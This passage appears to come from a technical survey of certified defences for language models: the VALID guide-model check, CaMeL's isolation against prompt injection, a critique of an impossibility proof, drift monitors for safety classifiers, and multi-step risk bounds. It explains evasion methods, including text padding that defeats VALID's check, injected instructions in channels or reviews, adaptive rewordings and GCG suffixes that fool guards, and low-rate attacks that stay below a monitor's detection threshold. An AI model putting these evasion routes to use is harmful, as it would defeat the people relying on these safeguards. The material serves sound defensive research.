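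Their method, VALID, uses a capable general model as the main model and a small guide model that the developer trains only on texts about the assistant's subject. The guide scores answers without seeing the prompt. For a prompt x and an answer y of N tokens, let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model writes y, and G(y) the probability that the guide does.

The main model writes an answer, and the system returns it only if

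log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where k is a limit that the developer chooses. If the answer fails this check, the main model tries again, up to T times in total. If every answer fails, the system declines to answer.

To see why this gives a guarantee, take one particular answer y and one round. If y passes the check, L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), so the main model writes y with at most that probability. If y fails, the system never returns it. Either way, the chance of returning y in that round is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). By the union bound, the chance over T rounds is at most

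T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

An attacker can choose the prompt x freely but cannot change the limit, because the guide does not take x as input. A prompt that makes the main model more likely to write a forbidden answer also raises L(y|x), which makes the answer more likely to fail.

The inequality has the same form as the earlier one, which used a maximum ratio to compare attack texts with a paraphrase engine's output. But here the developer runs both models and can enforce the ratio.

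### One answer worked through

Emde and colleagues illustrate the check with constant probabilities per token. The main model gives each token a probability of 0.1 in both a health answer and a tax-fraud answer, while the guide gives each token 0.05 in the health answer and 0.01 in the tax-fraud answer. If each answer has ten tokens, the system makes one attempt (T = 1), and k is 2, the main model's probability may exceed the guide's by a factor of up to 4 per token.

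| | Health answer | Tax-fraud answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio per token (limit 4) | 2 | 10 |
| Result of the check | returned | rejected |
| Highest probability under any prompt | 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million | 0.04¹⁰, about 1 in 95 trillion |

If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model write this tax answer every time, the ratio becomes 100 per token and the system always rejects the answer. The answer can pass only if the prompt lowers the main model's probability to 0.04 per token, and the model then writes it about once in 95 trillion tries.

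The bound covers one exact answer, but an attacker would accept any wording of the tax advice. Adding up the limits for all forbidden answers of length N gives T·2^(kN) times the probability that the guide writes any of them. For ten tokens and k = 2, the multiplier is about a million. To keep the combined limit for all forbidden ten-token answers at 1%, the guide would have to write such an answer less than about once in 100 million tries. Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable because nobody can list every forbidden answer, so they instead report the highest limit for any single answer in a finite test set.

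This matters when a developer converts the certificate into a yearly risk. Emde and colleagues consider a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from the forbidden test set a year. They recommend limiting the probability of each forbidden answer to about one in a billion. The system handles about 315 million requests a year, so this limit is low enough for any one forbidden answer. But if the test set has 1,000 answers, each at the limit, the certificate allows up to 315 of them a year.

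### What VALID costs and where it fails

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B, and the guide was about a fortieth of its size, with 184 million parameters. They trained the guide from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, then on the main model's answers. They used general-knowledge answers from another dataset as the forbidden set.

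When k was set so that the check rejected 10% of on-topic texts, the limit on the probability of output was below one in ten billion for at least 95% of the forbidden test texts in each of the three domains. For the medical system, the median limit was about 24 orders of magnitude below the main model's probability of writing the same answer to an ordinary prompt. Any exact sentence of ordinary length is improbable, so these numbers are less impressive than they sound. The limit is useful because it still holds for a prompt designed to force the system to write that sentence.

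Tighter limits cause the check to reject more correct answers. The unprotected medical model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research. Emde and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right option and the reference answer also passed the check. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of one in 100,000 for every forbidden test answer, and to 47.7% with a limit of one in ten billion. The developer also has to train a guide, run it on every answer and spend compute on any repeated attempts. Repeated attempts recover some good answers, but each one raises the limit.

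The guide also makes errors because it does not see the prompt. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one to a question about showering, but a tax chatbot's guide gives it the same score in both cases. A small guide also cannot reliably distinguish a correct medical sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. Emde and colleagues concede that VALID probably cannot align a model, only stop it from responding on other subjects. Dangerous medical advice from a medical chatbot is on topic, so VALID may not block it.

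Emde and colleagues also discuss an attacker who tells the model to repeat some text before giving the forbidden answer. Suppose, with the constants above, that the attacker makes the model copy 47 tokens of very predictable medical text before the ten-token tax answer, and that the guide gives each copied token a probability of 0.5. If the main model writes all 57 tokens with near certainty, the left side of the check is 47 × 1 + 10 × 6.64 = 113.4, just under the limit of 114, so the system returns the whole text. The theorem still holds, but its limit for this text is above 100%, so it gives no protection. Applying the check to each sentence separately would stop this example, but would probably also reject more good answers.

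Emde and colleagues point out that the attacker learns only whether the system accepted an answer, not the score the guide gave it. Withholding the score slows a search for good padding, but it is not part of the proof.

VALID suits narrow assistants because the guide has to assign high probability to allowed answers and extremely low probability to forbidden ones. A guide for a general assistant would have to learn chemistry, tax law and computer security, where harmful answers use mostly the same words as harmless ones. If the guide in the example assigned the tax answer a probability of 0.04 per token instead of 0.01, the ratio would be 2.5 and the answer would pass.

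### Restricting what can determine an agent's actions

When an AI agent can call tools, the worst harm is often an action it takes, such as paying the wrong account. Many attacks on agents are indirect prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. A content filter is meant to recognise those instructions. The alternative is to build the agent so that outside text cannot determine what it does.

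The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and then proposes an extension. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads emails, documents and other untrusted text, but has no access to tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

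Nikolaou and colleagues give a three-step plan in which the agent reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who can post in the channel could write a message telling the agent to delete every file. However the message is worded, the plan contains no step that deletes files, and the quarantined model can return only a value for the variable that holds the address.

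The attacker can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call after checking it and its labels. If the policy forbids sending messages to an address that came from an untrusted source, the interpreter blocks the call.

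The agent is guaranteed to make only calls that the plan contains and the policies allow, whatever text untrusted sources contain. If the plan branches on an extracted value, an attacker may be able to influence which branch runs but cannot add a new one. This worst-case guarantee does not require the quarantined model to resist any injected text.

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on other conditions. The threat model treats the user's request, the system prompt and the output of some tools as trusted, so if a user pastes a malicious document into the request, that document is trusted too. The interpreter must be free of relevant bugs, the labels must be correct, and the policies must forbid what the developer wants forbidden. CaMeL also doesn't protect against a user who is the attacker, which is the usual case in a jailbreak.

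The argument for CaMeL is also less formal than a theorem about the running code. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's dynamic typing and error handling make the flow of information hard to analyse, which prevents strong guarantees. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that runs before the agent calls any tool. Their system converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every order in which its steps could run. A standard verification program then checks the map against rules, such as one that lets the agent isolate a computer from the network only with approval. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time and can't naturally express a rule such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check can reject a safe plan, but it should not miss a violation because of a loop.

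### Lost work and remaining harms

The main drawback is that the policy blocks the message to Bob even if nobody has attacked the channel, because his address comes from untrusted text. Paying an invoice raises the same problem. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example policy that forbids payments if untrusted text determined the recipient or the amount. An invoice from outside normally supplies both, so the agent could not pay it. A looser policy would let a forged invoice through. The developer could ask the user to confirm each blocked call, but then the protection depends on whether the user notices a wrong account number.

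According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks, and performed about as well on the tasks as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the remaining loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems likely for tasks that fail because of a poor plan, but better planning won't help with the invoice, because the policy would still block the payment.

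In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared defences using an attacker that rewrites its injections according to which ones succeed. Filters and special prompt layouts often performed much better against fixed attacks than against this attacker. Some designs that restrict the agent's actions still protected it, as one would expect if the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But Ma, Li and colleagues point out that these designs need a clear specification of what the agent should do. Attacks worked best when the user named no action and told the agent to follow whatever a document said. Such a request provides no intended action to compare a tool call with, and people often use agents this way because they want to delegate the details.

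An attack can do harm without causing a forbidden tool call. If a user asks for a summary of reviews and one review contains an injection, the quarantined model may return a false summary. The user might then read that a dangerous product is safe, or see a fraudster's phone number in place of the company's, even though the plan and the policies worked correctly. The interface could at least use the labels to mark the summary as coming from an untrusted source. An attacker can also supply a wrong value for a call that the policy allows, such as a false date for a calendar entry. A developer should therefore state a CaMeL guarantee as a list of actions that outside text can't cause, rather than as "secure against prompt injection", which would imply protection from these harms too.

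### The claim that no guardrails can be robust

A published argument, if correct, would rule out guarantees like these. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims to prove that some adversarial prompts will evade any finite set of guardrails. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof.

Vassilev assumes that every decision an AI system makes is a computation and that, in the ideal case, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. A second version covers systems with a maximum prompt length. He represents guardrails as a checker, which receives a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof establishes it. His main theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement it can't confirm with any proof. This adapts Gregory Chaitin's form of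 Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The unprovable statement in Vassilev's proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. Suppose the checker could confirm this for some x and a very large n. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that x. The program would only need to store n and some fixed instructions, so it would be much shorter than n, which contradicts the confirmed statement.

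Vassilev's proof is about how far a text can be compressed, which is a separate question from whether the text is harmful or whether a guard blocks it. A guard can block a request for a bomb recipe without computing the length of the shortest program that prints the request. The prompt x in the proof also comes from a set that Vassilev defines as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the policy already blocks it.

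A filter whose only rule is to block every prompt is a simple counterexample, because no adversarial prompt gets past it. It is useless, but the theorem does not require a guard to be useful. A proof of the claim would have to define harm separately from the policy, require the guard to pass a reasonable share of harmless prompts, and then show that it must also pass a harmful one.

Vassilev's argument does not apply to CaMeL or VALID, because neither has to prove anything about the prompt. CaMeL's interpreter only has to read the label on a recipient's address, and VALID only has to compare two probabilities. Vassilev counts safety interlocks, approval workflows and policy engines as guardrails, so he does intend his result to cover designs such as CaMeL. The argument also does not apply to Erase-and-Check, whose guarantee for added suffixes has a short, valid proof.

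Vassilev's practical conclusion is still reasonable for guards that have to judge meaning, whether or not the theorem supports it, because adaptive attackers have beaten many of them. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

### Noticing that the attacks have changed

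Continuous updating requires a developer to notice when traffic no longer resembles the test data. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that uses only a guard's scores, without labels. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. It raises an alarm if this difference exceeds a threshold that Leong set using harmless traffic.

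Each test sent 500 harmless prompts to a guard, followed by 300 from a different source, such as rewordings of harmful prompts by GPT-4o. The 800 tests covered four guards, five kinds of change and two window sizes, with 20 repetitions of each combination. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm went off after the change but not on a matching stream of harmless prompts. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. On GPT-4o's rewordings, the delay averaged 28 to 35 prompts for two small guards, but 70 for Llama Guard 3 and 86 for ShieldGemma.

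These delays apply when all the traffic changes abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong notes that the monitor detects this change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy. Real attacks usually arrive among many ordinary requests. In a simulation with one guard, attacks had to make up at least 20% of the traffic for the monitor to detect them in 80% of runs. At that rate, detection took about 365 prompts, about 73 of them attacks. A detector that adds up small deviations over time found attacks at 4% of traffic, the lowest rate tested, after about 930 prompts. An attacker who sends one prompt in a thousand is far below that rate.

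Ordinary variety in the traffic also causes false alarms. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

Such a monitor also has trouble detecting the attacks that matter most, those that fool the guard, because they get normal scores. Leong took 22 prompts with gibberish suffixes that had changed one guard's verdict from unsafe to safe. Streaming them through that guard produced no valid detection in 38 of 40 runs.

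### What recalibration can promise

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to correct the guard's decisions through conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. The system uses 300 labelled examples to choose how large the sets must be to contain the right label at least 90% of the time. The guard abstains if a set contains both labels or neither. The 90% guarantee holds as long as new prompts resemble the labelled ones.

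When the traffic changes, the system gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts, without collecting new labels. To set the weights, it trains a small classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones using the guard's internal representations of them. If the new prompts are very different, this classifier separates the two groups perfectly and gives every old example the same minimum weight. The correction then has almost no effect, as happened with three of the four guards.

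The table shows how often the set contained the right label, before and after a change to GPT-4o's rewordings of harmful prompts.

| Guard | Before the change | After, no correction | After, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (fine-tuned) | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

When the new prompts were published jailbreaks rather than rewordings, reducing the representations to 32 dimensions before comparing them raised Llama Guard's figure from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong didn't test this reduction on the rewordings. The test is also harsher than ordinary drift, because all the labelled examples were harmless and all the new prompts counted as harmful.

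Leong describes the correction as a heuristic without a guarantee, so it provides no bound after the traffic changes. A developer who wants a new bound, for instance from CPS or CRISP, needs someone to find and label attacks in the new traffic while the old guard is still running. The new bound holds only until the attacks change again.

Leong also ran a small adaptive test against the fine-tuned DeBERTa guard. GPT-5.1 reworded 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each, using the guard's score as feedback. It got one of the 30 below the guard's threshold of 0.5, with a score of 0.47. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this attack's success rate is about 15%, if the 30 prompts are independent draws.

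Leong had planned 100 prompts with 100 rounds each, so the attack used only 6% of the intended effort. The result of a 20-round search is weak evidence of what a 100-round search would find, especially when the best score was so close to the cut-off. The same guard did much worse against GCG, which changed the guard's verdict on 47 of 100 prompts. A developer who had run only the rewording test would have trusted the guard far too much.

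### How much evidence a sequence of steps needs

Many harmful tasks take several steps, and a tester may have a record of failures at every one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a record implies for an agent that can keep trying. It divides a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. The tester prepares a starting point just before each milestone, runs the agent from there several times, and records whether it passes.

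They apply this to a published evaluation in which two Gemini 1.0 models attempted a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten runs at each milestone. If the chance of passing were the same at every milestone, the usual bound for 40 failures would put it at 8.8% or less with 97.5% confidence. The product of the four chances would then be at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. Unequal chances that are consistent with the record can't make the product larger.

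How quickly the risk grows with more attempts depends on what a failure costs. Suppose any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It then needs four successes in a row, and B attempts contain B − 3 places where such a run could start. By the union bound,

Pr[the agent finishes] ≤ (B − 3) · p₁p₂p₃p₄.

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the four successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, so B − 3 becomes C(B, 4), which grows much faster. An exact calculation for this case gives a limit of only ten attempts.

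| | Every failure restarts the task | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed by the 40 failures, for a risk of at most 1% | 169 (185 by a computer-assisted proof) | 10 |
| Failures needed to certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts | about 1,200 | about 16 million |

Someone extracting information from a chatbot usually falls in the right-hand column, because a refusal doesn't erase what earlier answers revealed. The record that looks sufficient for 169 attempts may therefore cover only ten.

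The theorem covers agents that adapt, provided that the chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. They also assume that no other route to the goal exists.

They show why a cap on the average chance would not be enough. Suppose some hidden condition holds in 1% of campaigns, and every attempt succeeds when it holds and fails otherwise. Each milestone then has a 1% chance on a first attempt. If the milestones were independent, two attempts would complete two milestones in 1 of every 10,000 campaigns, but here they do so in 1 of every 100.

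An attacker who finds a working jailbreak creates such a condition. Until then, each attempt may succeed as rarely as it did in the test, but afterwards the attacker can reuse the prompt at every later milestone where it works, and the measured failure rates no longer apply.
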